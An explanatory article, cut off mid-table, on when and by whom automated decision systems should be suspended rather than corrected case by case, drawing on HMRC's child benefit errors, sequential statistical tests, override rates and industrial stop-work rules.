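# Authority to suspend an automated decision system, as distinct from overriding single outputs

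## What is the difference between overriding an output and suspending a system?

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions about many cases using the same rules or model. Welfare agencies use such systems to flag claims that may be fraudulent, and hospitals use them to flag scans that may show a bleed. The organisation usually keeps people in the process to check the outputs. A person who checks them case by case, such as a caseworker, nurse, radiologist or compliance officer, is a frontline reviewer.

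A reviewer who finds a wrong output can normally override it by rejecting or changing it. For example, a claimant receives a payment that the system had refused, or a scan goes back with a corrected report. The system then processes the next case as before. A suspension takes the system, or a defined part of it, out of use until someone decides that it may resume, so it changes how the organisation handles future cases.

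Overrides are the natural remedy for unrelated errors, since each needs its own correction anyway. Systematic errors, however, have a common cause and so recur across many cases.

The UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), made such an error in 2025. It pays child benefit to families living in the UK, and had begun using Home Office travel records to find claimants who had moved abroad. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Ireland, over the land border, appeared in the data not to have returned. Between August and October, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and stopped payment at the start of each one, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). The auditors estimated that 59% of the matches HMRC investigated were eligible claimants or dropped out after a check of payroll records. One mother, Eve Craven,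 lost her child benefit after a five-day trip to New York with her son, according to the BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments*. Restoring Craven's payment would not have prevented the same error for other travellers with gaps in their records.

### A worked example

Suppose an agency issues 10,000 decisions a week and a faulty rule makes 600 of them (6%) wrong. Reviewers check one decision in ten, so they see about 60 of the wrong ones. They catch half of those and override 30. The other 570 wrong decisions stand, and another 570 will stand the following week if the system keeps running.

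Better reviewing helps less than one might expect. If the reviewers caught every error they saw, 540 wrong decisions would still go out. If they read all 10,000 decisions at their present accuracy, 300 would, and the agency would need about ten times the reviewing staff. In general, the number left standing is

N × e × (1 − s × c)

where N is the number of decisions, e the error rate, s the share of decisions that reviewers see, and c the share of errors they catch among those. In the example s × c is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%.

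A suspension prevents all 600 wrong decisions, but it also delays the 9,400 that would have been right. In a benefits agency, some of those delays affect people waiting for rent money. While the system is suspended, the organisation has to decide all 10,000 cases another way, called its fallback, or tell people to wait. Reviewers who check 1,000 cases a week would need ten weeks to decide one week's caseload, even if deciding a case from scratch took no longer than checking one, and they would make mistakes too. A suspension is therefore not automatically the cautious choice.

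Suspending a system also does not repair decisions it has already issued. When HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October 2025, staff still had to resolve the cases of claimants already under enquiry. The National Audit Office found that, for claimants who turned out to be eligible, HMRC had completed about 76% of enquiries by mid-November and 93% by the end of December.

### The range between the two acts

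An organisation usually has several options between correcting one case and switching off the whole system. They differ in what happens to the next person with the same circumstances.

| Act | What someone does | The next case of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Flag a case | Records a doubt about an output, which may still take effect | The system handles it as before |
| Override | Rejects or changes one output | The system handles it as before |
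| Decline to use the system for a case | Decides that case without the system | The system handles it, unless the reviewer declines again |
| Partial suspension | Takes the system out of use for one function, group of people, site or software version | Goes to the fallback, if it falls within the suspended part |
| Return to an earlier version | Replaces the faulty version with one that worked | Goes through the older version |
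| Full suspension | Takes the whole system out of use | Goes to the fallback |

Partial suspension can prevent the same errors as full suspension while delaying far fewer sound decisions. Suppose the faulty rule in the example affects only the 1,500 weekly claims that mention income from abroad. Suspending the system for those claims prevents all 600 errors, delays 900 sound decisions and lets the other 8,500 claims go through. But the agency has to know which claims the fault affects and be able to separate them from the rest.

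Australian officials suspended too little of an automated system in 2024. The Targeted Compliance Framework, which is largely automated, penalises job seekers who miss required tasks such as appointments. From 2022 the law required officials to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling payments, but the system kept cancelling them automatically, and 964 people lost their income support this way. On 4 July 2024 the head of the responsible department paused cancellations under one section of the social security law. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), another 45 people then lost payments under a different section, and the department head did not pause those cancellations until 24 September. Parts of the framework were still out of use when the Ombudsman published the report in August 2025. Shepparton News reported that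 the department's secretary, Simon Duggan, told a Senate committee that the repair needed an extended period.

The opposite problem arises when nobody can separate the cases. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as the legal scholar Oren Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026). Full access returned on 1 July. If nobody has built a partial suspension into the software beforehand, it may become a full one.

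*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for developers of the most capable AI models, has the most detailed list of intermediate measures. These include blocking particular users, capping the number of outputs, removing features, forbidding certain uses and shutting the model down. The paper favours targeted restrictions where they are sufficient, because a shutdown can break what others have built on the model and in some industries could lead to deaths. It also allows for keeping selected customers connected while everyone else loses access. The paper is about catastrophic risk, but its reasoning about people who depend on a service also applies to child benefit.

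HMRC used several of these measures in turn. It stopped opening new enquiries while staff worked through the open ones, which is a partial suspension limited to one function. It also brought back a simplified version of a payroll check that it had used in its 2024 pilot and then dropped. In the pilot, that check had removed 12% of matches before anyone contacted the claimant, so restoring it was a partial return to an earlier version of the system. Resumption is the decision to put a suspended system back into use, including any conditions on that use. HMRC resumed in March 2026 with a cap of 50 new cases a week, and doubled the cap in the second half of April.

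A suspension can also be limited by time. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) proposes such limits for the algorithms that run buildings, power and transport in cities. A duty engineer could pause an algorithm for up to four hours, a municipal controller could pause a policy for up to 72 hours, and a civic board could impose a hold of up to 30 days. The proposal uses the word "override" for all of these, although each is a suspension because it takes something out of use for a time. The scheme would give the person nearest the problem a real power to stop, and the short limit would contain the damage if that person is wrong.

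### Why power over cases does not bring power over the system

A reviewer usually overrides an output by using a field on a case screen. Suspending the system means changing a configuration, cutting off a data feed or instructing a supplier, and the reviewer's login rarely allows any of these. This is because the reviewer is responsible for individual cases, while someone else is responsible for the system, its budget and its contract.

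This arrangement is sensible in that a mistaken suspension stalls thousands of files, while a mistaken override affects only one. But it also leaves the decision to managers, who see the effects of stopping more directly than the effects of carrying on. HMRC had forecast savings of £366 million over five years from its travel-data checks. It estimated £60 million from the first rollout, against an initial assumption of £128 million for 2025-26, and the National Audit Office attributed the lower first-year figure to fewer completed enquiries than planned. Managers see that shortfall in the accounts, but caseworkers are the ones who take calls from parents whose payments have stopped.

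*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an invented example from radiology. A radiologist who spots a wrong output from a diagnostic tool overrides it and corrects the report. In response to the same fault, a governance committee limits the tool to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor. The radiologist has direct power only over the report, but can report a pattern of errors to others. An escalation channel is the route by which a reviewer's concern reaches someone who can suspend the system.

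Sometimes it is unclear who should receive a request to suspend a system. HMRC appointed no single senior owner for its travel-data checks, and operational staff decided to drop the upfront payroll check, largely because the temporary workers on the project lacked the experience to carry it out. HMRC changed course within two to four weeks of the problems emerging, but a reviewer who wanted the checks halted in September would have had no obvious person to ask.

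Authority is divided further when a system comes from an outside supplier. The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A hospital can stop using a diagnostic tool on its own wards, but it generally cannot repair the underlying model or withdraw it from other hospitals.

When every decision needs a reviewer's signature, a reviewer can block a decision by refusing to sign, and reviewers could halt the system if they all refused. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls a person in this position a "gate", and a person who can step in while the process runs by default a "switch". A collective refusal would be closer to a strike than to a procedure, though, and if only one reviewer refuses, the file probably goes to a colleague. In the worked example, refusing to sign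 would achieve little because nine decisions in ten take effect without any reviewer.

### Knowledge and causal power

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions for a person to oversee such a system effectively. The person needs causal power, meaning the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, and epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to recognise the risk and to know which action would reduce it. The person also needs self-control, which fatigue or boredom can destroy, and intentions that fit the role.

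In the worked example, the reviewers have too little knowledge and too little causal power. They can change the 1,000 decisions they see but none of the other 9,000. If 20 people share the reviewing, each catches about one or two of the 30 errors found per week, which may look like ordinary noise. A manager who adds up the overrides could see the pattern but may never have read a wrong decision. An organisation can therefore have the knowledge and the power without any one person having both.

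Sterz and colleagues wrote that a factory robot working beside a person may need a stop button, while for a tool that assesses university applications it might be enough to disregard the output and forward possible issues to the provider. The second approach is reasonable where a committee reads every application anyway, but where reviewers only check a sample, it leaves most of the errors in place until the provider acts. The paper uses the term "pseudo-option" for cases such as a broken stop button, or a setting where by default nobody takes the person's actions into account. A reporting form that no one reads is also a pseudo-option. Gaube and colleagues warned of the result, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

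### Perez's four questions

Perez objected to the phrase "kill switch" because it makes stopping sound like a single mechanical act. According to Perez, anyone designing a stop has to settle what can technically be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts.

Anyone present may press the red button to stop an escalator, and nobody needs training to recognise the danger. Yet in February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man trapped at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. He died ten days later. A chemical plant is harder to stop safely, since an abrupt halt can release the material it contains. Trained operators therefore shut it down in a set order, at thresholds that engineers have fixed in advance.

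A benefits agency has to work out what it can suspend, who can order it, and what evidence is enough. Its technicians may be able to turn off one faulty rule, or only the whole program. The authority to do so may lie with a head of operations, a minister or a supplier. Thirty overrides in a week might be enough evidence, or the agency might insist on a full audit first. The agency also has to decide whose knowledge counts, which is easy to overlook and most directly affects the caseworkers who review outputs. A caseworker's account of what keeps going wrong may be grounds for a stop, or it may not count until an analyst has confirmed it with statistics.

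The authority to suspend a system, the technical means to do it, and the knowledge that something is wrong can lie with different people. Perez wrote that with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, the party with the legal authority to halt the system may lack the technical means, and the party best placed to see the danger may have neither. The same division can occur in an ordinary decision system. In HMRC's case, the Home Office matched the travel data, HMRC opened the enquiries, and the claimants knew that they had come home.

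## How much evidence of error should be enough to suspend a system?

One wrong decision is rarely enough to justify suspending a system, because every system that decides many cases gets some wrong. The evidence has to show that errors have become more common or that they share a cause. A reviewer working alone would struggle to show either.

### Why one reviewer rarely sees enough

Suppose the same benefits agency has 20 reviewers who each check 10 decisions a day, and that a faulty rule raises the share of wrong decisions from 2% to 6%. A reviewer checks 50 decisions a week, and can expect to see one error in a normal week and three in a faulty one. Chance easily hides that difference, since about 8% of reviewers would see three or more errors in a normal week and about 19% would see one or none in a faulty week. If the reviewers pool their results for a faulty week, they have 1,000 decisions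 with about 60 errors instead of the usual 20, and chance almost never produces a gap that large.

This arithmetic works only if reviewers see a random sample. An agency may instead send them only refusals, in which case they will never see a wrong approval, or only the cases that the software marks as uncertain, in which case they will find many errors even in a sound system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that nobody can check a system's fairness at the bedside, and that hospitals have to monitor it across the whole system. Gaube and colleagues assign this monitoring to a separate layer of "systemic" oversight, which uses data collected over days or weeks.

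People can also miss a fault in a system while they are using it. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds with advice from an AI system. They told participants that the system was 96% accurate. Its actual accuracy was 90% in the first ten cases, 60% in the next ten, 50% in the ten after that, and zero in the last ten. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 37.5% said they had noticed. The laboratory task was short and artificial, but the fault was far larger than a rise in errors from 2% to 6%.

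### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s for quality control in manufacturing. It updates a running score after every case, so nobody has to fix the size of the sample in advance. For the benefits agency it works like this:

1. The agency chooses the two error rates it wants to tell apart, here 2% (normal) and 6% (faulty).
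2. It chooses the risks it will accept, here a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real fault.
3. Each error adds ln(0.06/0.02) = ln 3, or about 1.10, to the score. Each correct case adds ln(0.94/0.98), which means it subtracts about 0.042.
4. The alarm sounds when the score reaches ln(0.90/0.01), about 4.5. If the score falls to ln(0.10/0.99), about −2.3, the agency concludes that the system is normal. Between the two it keeps checking.

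One error counts against the system as much as 26 correct cases count in its favor, because errors are three times as likely if the system is faulty, while correct cases are almost equally likely whether or not it is. Five errors in a row would trigger the alarm, as would six errors in 56 cases.

If the system is faulty, the score rises by an average of 0.06 × 1.10 − 0.94 × 0.042 per case, or about 0.027. The average score at which the test ends is about 3.8, and dividing it by this figure (Wald's approximation) gives about 143 checked cases. One reviewer would need 14 working days for this. At 10,000 decisions a week, the fault would have caused more than 1,100 extra wrong decisions in that time. Twenty reviewers who pool their results would need less than a day.

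If reviewers miss half the errors, they see error rates of 1% and 3%. The test then needs about 290 cases, which takes one reviewer 29 days, or 20 reviewers a day and a half if they pool their results. Missing half the errors therefore doubles the delay, but not pooling results makes it 20 times as long.

The test needs one change before an agency can leave it running for years. The score drifts downwards while the system is working properly, and after 1,000 sound cases it would be near −19 if nobody reset it. A new fault would then take about 870 cases to trigger the alarm. *Debate*, a 2016 comparison of ways to monitor surgeons, describes a common remedy, which is to stop the score from falling below zero. Monitoring then never ends with a finding that the system is sound, so there will eventually be a false alarm. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide how often false alarms are acceptable.

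Sorting errors by claim type before counting them also helps. Suppose the faulty rule affects only one type, about 15% of all claims, and raises its error rate from 2% to 30%. If the agency tests only those claims, two errors in four cases are enough. But it does not know in advance which type is affected, so it has to test them all, and each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. With 20 claim types, keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 1% raises the threshold to about 7.5, which takes three errors in four cases to reach.

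Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, applied this idea to reports from affected people. Their test raises an alarm when a group makes up a much larger share of the reports than of the population. They ran it on past US reports of myocarditis (heart inflammation) after COVID-19 vaccination, and it flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the settings. The task was easier because they already knew which illness to look for.

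Some groups also complain more readily than others. Dai and colleagues showed how to correct for this. If a group's share of reports is β times its share of the population, and its members report harm at most b times as readily as average, then its true risk is at least β/b times the average. For example, a group with a β of 1.75 and a b of 1.25 has at least 1.4 times the average risk. The same correction would apply to a team of reviewers who override more readily than their colleagues.

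### What the test would have caught in medicine

Hospitals also have to tell a run of bad luck from a real problem. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied a version of the test that allows for how likely patients were to die anyway. In the 1984 to 1995 data on infant heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, the test could have raised an alarm after a national surgical register for 1991 was published. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered more than 200 patients before his arrest in 1998. The test could have raised an alarm about him in 1985 or only in 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison group.

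The choice of data and baseline therefore changed the date of the alarm by twelve years. The benefits agency's test has the same weakness because it depends on knowing that 2% is normal, which the agency can learn only while the system is working properly.

Even the early date for Shipman was theoretical, because nobody had death rates for individual family doctors at the time (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004, *Shipman's statistical legacy*). When researchers at Imperial College London later assembled these rates for 1,009 doctors, 12, including Shipman, crossed the alarm threshold between 1993 and 1999. The other 11 had many patients in care homes, which probably explained their figures. The researchers wanted an alarm to lead to an audit rather than recrimination (Thomas, 2003, *Could maths have caught Shipman?*).

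The test has also done reasonably well on ordinary data. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* (2011) covers 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts. The automated test flagged six cases in which a hospital had unusually high mortality for the year, compared with five in the state's own reports.

In 2000 St George's Hospital in London suspended its heart transplant programme on much less formal evidence, because staff feared that more patients were dying than before. Newspapers reported eight deaths in the last ten cases. Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues later applied seven statistical tests to all 371 transplants (*Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates*, 2004). At the end of the series, three tests showed too many deaths and four did not. The researchers counted five deaths within 30 days among the last ten cases. The only run of ten with eight such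 deaths came much earlier, at the 230th operation.

The answer therefore depended on the choice of test, and Poloniecki and colleagues concluded that nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate when people choose the test after seeing the bad results. The suspension may still have been justified, since about twice as many patients had died in the most recent operations as their risk factors predicted. But the hospital would have had a firmer basis for stopping, or for carrying on, if it had agreed on a test beforehand.

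### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Testing the data repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm. Poloniecki and colleagues calculated that an ordinary test with a 5% risk of a false alarm when used once would have had a 17% risk if repeated after each of the 371 transplants. If the testing continued forever, a false alarm would be certain.

Clinical trials deal with this by planning the looks. A monitoring committee examines the results at set points and may recommend stopping if the difference between treatments is large enough. It judges this by the p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the treatments were in fact equal. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives the thresholds for a trial with five looks:

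| Rule | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 3 | Look 4 | Look 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haybittle-Peto | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Pocock | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 |
| O'Brien-Fleming | 0.000005 | 0.0013 | 0.0085 | 0.0228 | 0.0417 |

The O'Brien-Fleming rule makes it almost impossible to stop at the first look at the data, then lowers the threshold at each later look. Pocock's rule uses the same threshold at every look, so it allows an early stop on weaker evidence than O'Brien-Fleming does but requires stronger evidence at the end.

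Requiring stronger evidence to stop early makes sense in a clinical trial, because stopping too soon may leave doctors with an unreliable answer for years. But a benefits agency that suspends a rule by mistake can usually restart it the following week. The agency also learns little by letting a faulty rule run, since it can test the rule on old claims without paying or refusing anyone. Pocock's threshold, which stays the same at every check, therefore suits the agency better, as does Wald's test, which allows a stop after any case.

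### Override rates as evidence

An agency seldom knows which of its decisions were wrong, but it does know which ones its reviewers rejected, and several recent papers propose using these overrides as a warning. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) suggests that an institution compare override rates across types of task and record what experts chose instead. If experts keep replacing one recommendation with another, the institution learns where they differ from the system as well as how often.

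Reviewers override outputs for many reasons. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) lists duplicate messages, known exceptions and bad timing among the reasons for overriding hospital alerts, and advises managers not to rely on a single override rate. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* (2026) recommends separate rates by seniority and role. A specialist may be right to reject most alerts, and a junior doctor may accept most of them out of deference.

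Reviewers' deference to the system is the more serious difficulty, because it can hide a fault completely. Suppose reviewers catch half the errors when the error rate is 2%, so they override 1% of decisions. Over the next year they come to trust the system and catch only one error in six. If the error rate then rises to 6%, they still override 1% of decisions, so the override rate doesn't show that errors have tripled.

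Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contrary evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) treats changes in acceptance rates as a sign of reviewer fatigue, so a fall in overrides may mean that reviewers are tired rather than that the system has improved.

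The confidence a system displays also influences reviewers. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* reports that clinicians overrode 99.3% of diagnoses when the AI's confidence was between 70% and 79%, 48.1% when it was between 80% and 89%, and 1.7% when it was 90% or more. (The raw count printed beside the last figure would give 17%, so one of the two is a misprint.) A fault that produced confident wrong answers would therefore cause few overrides, while an update that only lowered the displayed confidence would cause many.

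Still, the experiment with heart sounds suggests that a rise in overrides can warn of a failing system even when reviewers miss the problem. In the last ten cases every output was wrong and participants were right 58% of the time, so they must have rejected 58% of the outputs and accepted the other 42%. In the first ten they rejected at most 29%, judging by the accuracy figures. Few participants noticed a change, but anyone tracking overrides across all of them would have seen the rate at least double.

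Half of the participants classified each sound before seeing the AI's advice and could then revise their answer. While the system was failing, their first answers stayed about as accurate as before, but their final answers got worse. An agency could therefore have reviewers decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's output, then count how often their decisions differ from the system's. This takes reviewing time, but reviewers' deference to the system cannot distort the count.

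Monitoring software is only a partial substitute. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) both adapt sequential tests to models in use and limit false alarms however long monitoring lasts. But the true outcome may arrive late, and in card fraud it can take days or weeks. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested substitutes for the missing outcomes on about 590,000 transactions. They detected every artificial change in the kind of transaction coming in, but missed a change in which transactions were fraudulent when the transactions themselves looked the same. A change in benefit law creates the same problem, because the claims look the same but the right decisions are different.

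### Weighing the cost of stopping against the cost of waiting

Wald's test limits how often the alarm is wrong, but it doesn't account for the harm a false or late alarm causes. Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar (1994) made a similar point about diagnostic tests. To decide on treatment, a doctor needs to know how accurate the test is, how likely the disease was before the test, and how likely it must be for treatment to be worthwhile.

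For a suspension, simple arithmetic gives that second figure. Let L be the daily cost of running a faulty system instead of a sound one, C the daily cost of using the fallback instead, and p the probability that the system is faulty. Carrying on costs p × L a day on average. Suspending costs C a day whether or not there is a fault. Suspension is therefore cheaper when p × L > C, or

p > C / L

In the example, the fault adds 80 wrong decisions a day. If each one costs £500 in hardship and repairs, L is £40,000 a day. Suppose the agency can return to an older version of the software, and the slower service and extra staff cost £8,000 a day. C is then £8,000, and C/L is 0.2. The agency should suspend the system once the probability of a fault passes 20%, even though a fault is still unlikely at that point.

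Wald's score helps to estimate p. If the score is S, the evidence has multiplied the odds of a fault by e^S. Suppose experience suggests that the system has a 1% chance of being faulty at any given time. Four errors in 32 checked cases are enough to produce a score of 3.2, which raises that probability to 20%. At Wald's alarm threshold of 4.5, the probability is about 48%. Because faults are rare to begin with, an alarm with a false-alarm risk of only 1% can still be wrong about half the time.

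The threshold depends heavily on the cost of the fallback. If the agency had no older version and had to decide all 2,000 daily claims by hand at an extra £25 each, C would be £50,000. That is more than L, so the rule would never justify a full suspension, even if the agency had proved the fault. An agency that prepares a cheap fallback in advance therefore needs less evidence to suspend the system.

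Some medical guidance already requires different evidence for investigating a problem than for stopping a system. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) recommends that laboratories define both warning and stop thresholds, and suspend use temporarily when safety is threatened. Spiegelhalter and Best wanted a cautious investigation in several stages after any alarm. Investigating first is appropriate when a doctor's reputation is at stake, but when C is small compared with L, it is better to suspend the software first and investigate afterwards.

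### What the rule leaves out

The rule compares one day of running with one day of fallback, so it leaves out what another day of checking would reveal. Just after a major update, the chance of a fault might be 10%. An error in the first case checked would raise it to 25%, enough to suspend the system under the rule. But a sensible manager would first have the 20 reviewers check more cases that afternoon.

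Restarting the system also costs money, since staff have to test it and clear a backlog. If restarting costs K and the suspension lasts T days, the threshold rises to (C + K/T)/L. With a K of £40,000 and a suspension of five days, the threshold rises from 20% to 40%.

Some harms cannot be reversed. A back payment makes up for a missed week of benefit, but it does not restore a tenancy the family lost in the meantime. An average of £500 per wrong decision does not show such cases, and an agency that gives them more weight will use a higher L and suspend sooner. It has to count the same harms under the fallback, because a family can also lose its home while waiting for a slow manual decision.

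An agency does not need to count errors before suspending a system that breaks the law. With Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, anyone who compared the law with the software could see that the automatic cancellations did not consider each person's circumstances, as the law required. Reviewers who checked only whether the software had followed its own rules might have found no errors. The comparison of costs does not apply either, because an agency may not keep breaking the law on the grounds that stopping is expensive. If the legal argument is in doubt, the agency needs a lawyer's opinion, and a larger sample of cases will not help.

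## How does stop-work authority work in industry, and do workers use it?

Stop-work authority is the recognised power of any worker to halt work that appears dangerous, without punishment. Oil companies, chemical plants and builders have used it for years. It is industry's closest equivalent to a frontline reviewer's authority to suspend an automated system.

Stop-work authority lets a worker halt a task for everyone. This goes further than the right to refuse dangerous work, which US safety regulations protect when the danger is imminent. A worker who refuses a task stays out of danger, but the employer may find someone else to do it, much as a benefits file can pass to another reviewer.

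US workplace safety law gives workers no general stop-work authority, according to the United Steelworkers' *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022), a guide for the union's local branches. It does give some workers a narrower authority in particular jobs. For example, a crane operator on a construction site may refuse to handle a load until a qualified person has determined that it is safe. Elsewhere the authority comes from company policy, a union contract or a rule specific to one industry.

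### The US offshore rule

One such rule covers oil and gas facilities in US federal waters. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused a vast oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Three years later, the offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), published a final rule that gave operators until June 2014 to set up stop-work procedures (Federal Register, 2013). The current text is in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR, *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*). BSEE (2025) planned to revise the offshore safety rules again, but the stop-work provisions had not changed as of August 2026.

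Suppose a contract welder on a platform smells gas just as a colleague is about to start welding. The rule works like this:

1. The welder may stop the job. All personnel have this authority, including contractors, and they may use it to halt other people's work or to decline a task of their own.
2. The danger has to be imminent. The rule defines this as any workplace condition, activity or practice that one could reasonably expect to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. The welder does not have to prove that there is a leak.
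3. Everyone who receives the order to stop must comply immediately. The person in charge of the job makes sure that it stops in an orderly and safe way, because dropping everything can create a new hazard.
4. Only one person may allow the work to resume. This is the individual with "ultimate work authority", the final say over operations on the facility, who must first determine that there is no imminent danger.
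5. Someone must put the decision to resume in writing as soon as practicable.
6. The operator's procedures must let people do all this without fear of reprisal.

The operator has to make sure that everyone always knows who holds ultimate work authority, including when it passes to someone else. If several facilities work together, one person holds it for the whole operation. HMRC's travel-data checks had no equivalent, since they had no single senior owner.

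Operators must also keep reminding people of the procedure. New workers learn it in orientation, and every safety meeting has to go over it. It also appears in every job safety analysis, a written breakdown of a job's steps and hazards that the crew signs before starting.

The rule makes work much easier to stop than to restart, because anyone may stop it on a reasonable fear, but restarting requires a finding by one named person. This is sensible when an hour's pause costs little and an explosion could kill the crew. However, the welder has no formal say in the restart, and the person who decides may also be worried about the schedule.

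Operators must keep records of stop-work training and reviews for two years and document each decision to resume work, but the stop-work section does not require them to record the stop itself or the reason for it. An inspector can therefore check that a company trains people to stop work, but may not be able to tell how often they do. When BSEE consulted on the rule, one commenter proposed an independent, anonymous survey at least every three years to find out whether measures such as work stoppage had become part of workplace culture. BSEE saw value in the idea but left it for future guidance or rulemaking.

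### California's refinery rule

Shutting down a refinery unit is a bigger step than stopping a weld, because units feed one another and a shutdown in one can disturb the rest. California's 2017 rule for oil refineries, which the United Steelworkers reprint in their guide, separates the power to raise the alarm from the power to shut down a unit.

Any employee, including a contractor's employee, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm. Any employee may also recommend that the operator in charge of a unit partly or completely shut down a process. The qualified operator in charge may do so with or without a recommendation. The rule does not mention management approval, and the union reads it as requiring none.

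The decision to shut down therefore rests with someone who works on the unit and knows how to stop it safely. A worker who sees a hazard has to persuade only one nearby colleague, which is much quicker than going through several layers of management. But if that colleague disagrees, the rule does not let the worker stop the unit.

California also omits the offshore rule's requirement that the danger be imminent. A shutdown needs a "process safety hazard", one that could cause a major incident, death or serious physical harm. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot regulate, has criticised the offshore rule for requiring imminent danger. Dangerous plants rely on several barriers, so that if one fails the others still prevent a disaster. Losing one barrier may not put anyone in imminent danger, but the CSB argued that losing a critical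 one should be enough to stop work.

California's record-keeping rules are stronger too. The employer must document every recommendation to shut down, every partial or complete shutdown, and every written hazard report and the response to it, so an inspector can see which recommendations the operators rejected. Workers may report hazards anonymously, and the employer has 30 days to reply in writing.

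The federal government moved towards stop-work authority for chemical plants in 2024 but began to retreat in February 2026, when the Environmental Protection Agency proposed changes to its 2024 accident-prevention rule. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) lists employee participation among the parts affected. *EPA Proposes Rollback of Chemical Accident Prevention Rules*, from the law firm Haynes Boone, says the proposal would rescind the stop-work provisions, while *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026), from another firm, Sidley, says it would limit the documentation they require. Even limiting the documentation would make it harder to find out whether workers use the authority.

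### Toyota's andon cord

Toyota's assembly lines have a more gradual way of stopping. Each car moves slowly through a series of stations, and the worker at each one has a set job to finish before the car leaves. A worker who finds a defect or falls behind pulls a cord above the line. This lights a signal board, called an andon, and a team leader comes to help while the line keeps moving. If they solve the problem before the car leaves the station, the team leader cancels the alert and the line doesn't stop. Otherwise that section of the line stops until they do.

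The first pull of the cord only summons help, so a worker can pull it on a slight suspicion. If the team leader doesn't come, the line stops. In most reporting systems, by contrast, a manager can keep the process running by not responding to a concern.

The andon cord is also used mainly for defects, such as a loose bolt or a missing part, whereas the offshore and refinery rules deal with danger to life. In that respect, the cord is closer to the problem of wrong automated decisions. If workers at one station keep pulling it for the same reason, the team leader has grounds to look for a common cause.

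### The Steelworkers' negotiated model

The United Steelworkers want stop-work authority in union contracts, so that workers do not have to depend on a manager's support for a company policy. Their main example is a 2021 agreement with the Delaware City refinery in Delaware, which sets out how a dispute moves upwards:

1. An employee who believes in good faith that a job is unsafe stops it and explains the concern to the supervisor and a union steward.
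2. The supervisor assesses the situation with the employee and, if necessary, brings in more senior managers and the union's safety representatives.
3. If that does not settle the matter, the department manager and the president of the local union assess it and report to the refinery manager.
4. If they conclude that the job is unsafe, management directs everyone to stay off it until it is safe.

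The union's template for other workplaces also lets the union take the dispute to an arbitrator if the employer still sees no danger. The employee stays off the job in the meantime. Under a contract with the steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs, an arbitrator who finds an unsafe condition must order the company to correct it before the employee returns.

Employees who use the Delaware City process lose no pay, seniority or benefits, even if there was no danger. Each use goes into an electronic reporting system, and a joint committee of managers and union members reviews the entries to find improvements for the whole refinery. The template also calls for a record when someone only threatens to stop work.

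Under the guide, management also may not restart the job or assign it to more willing workers, including those on the next shift, until the safety issues are resolved to the satisfaction of the employee, the union and the employer. A long dispute therefore delays production, which gives managers a reason to settle it.

Under the guide, a worker who sees a hazard in a specific job stops that job. If the hazard involves a whole facility operation, however, the worker recommends to a supervisor that the operation stop and contacts the union. As in California, shutting down the larger process takes a second person.

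| Arrangement | Who can act | What happens at once | Who decides on the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore rule | Anyone working on the facility | The work stops | The person with ultimate work authority |
| California refinery rule | Anyone may recommend a shutdown, and the unit's qualified operator may carry it out | The process runs until the operator decides | The stop-work provisions do not specify |
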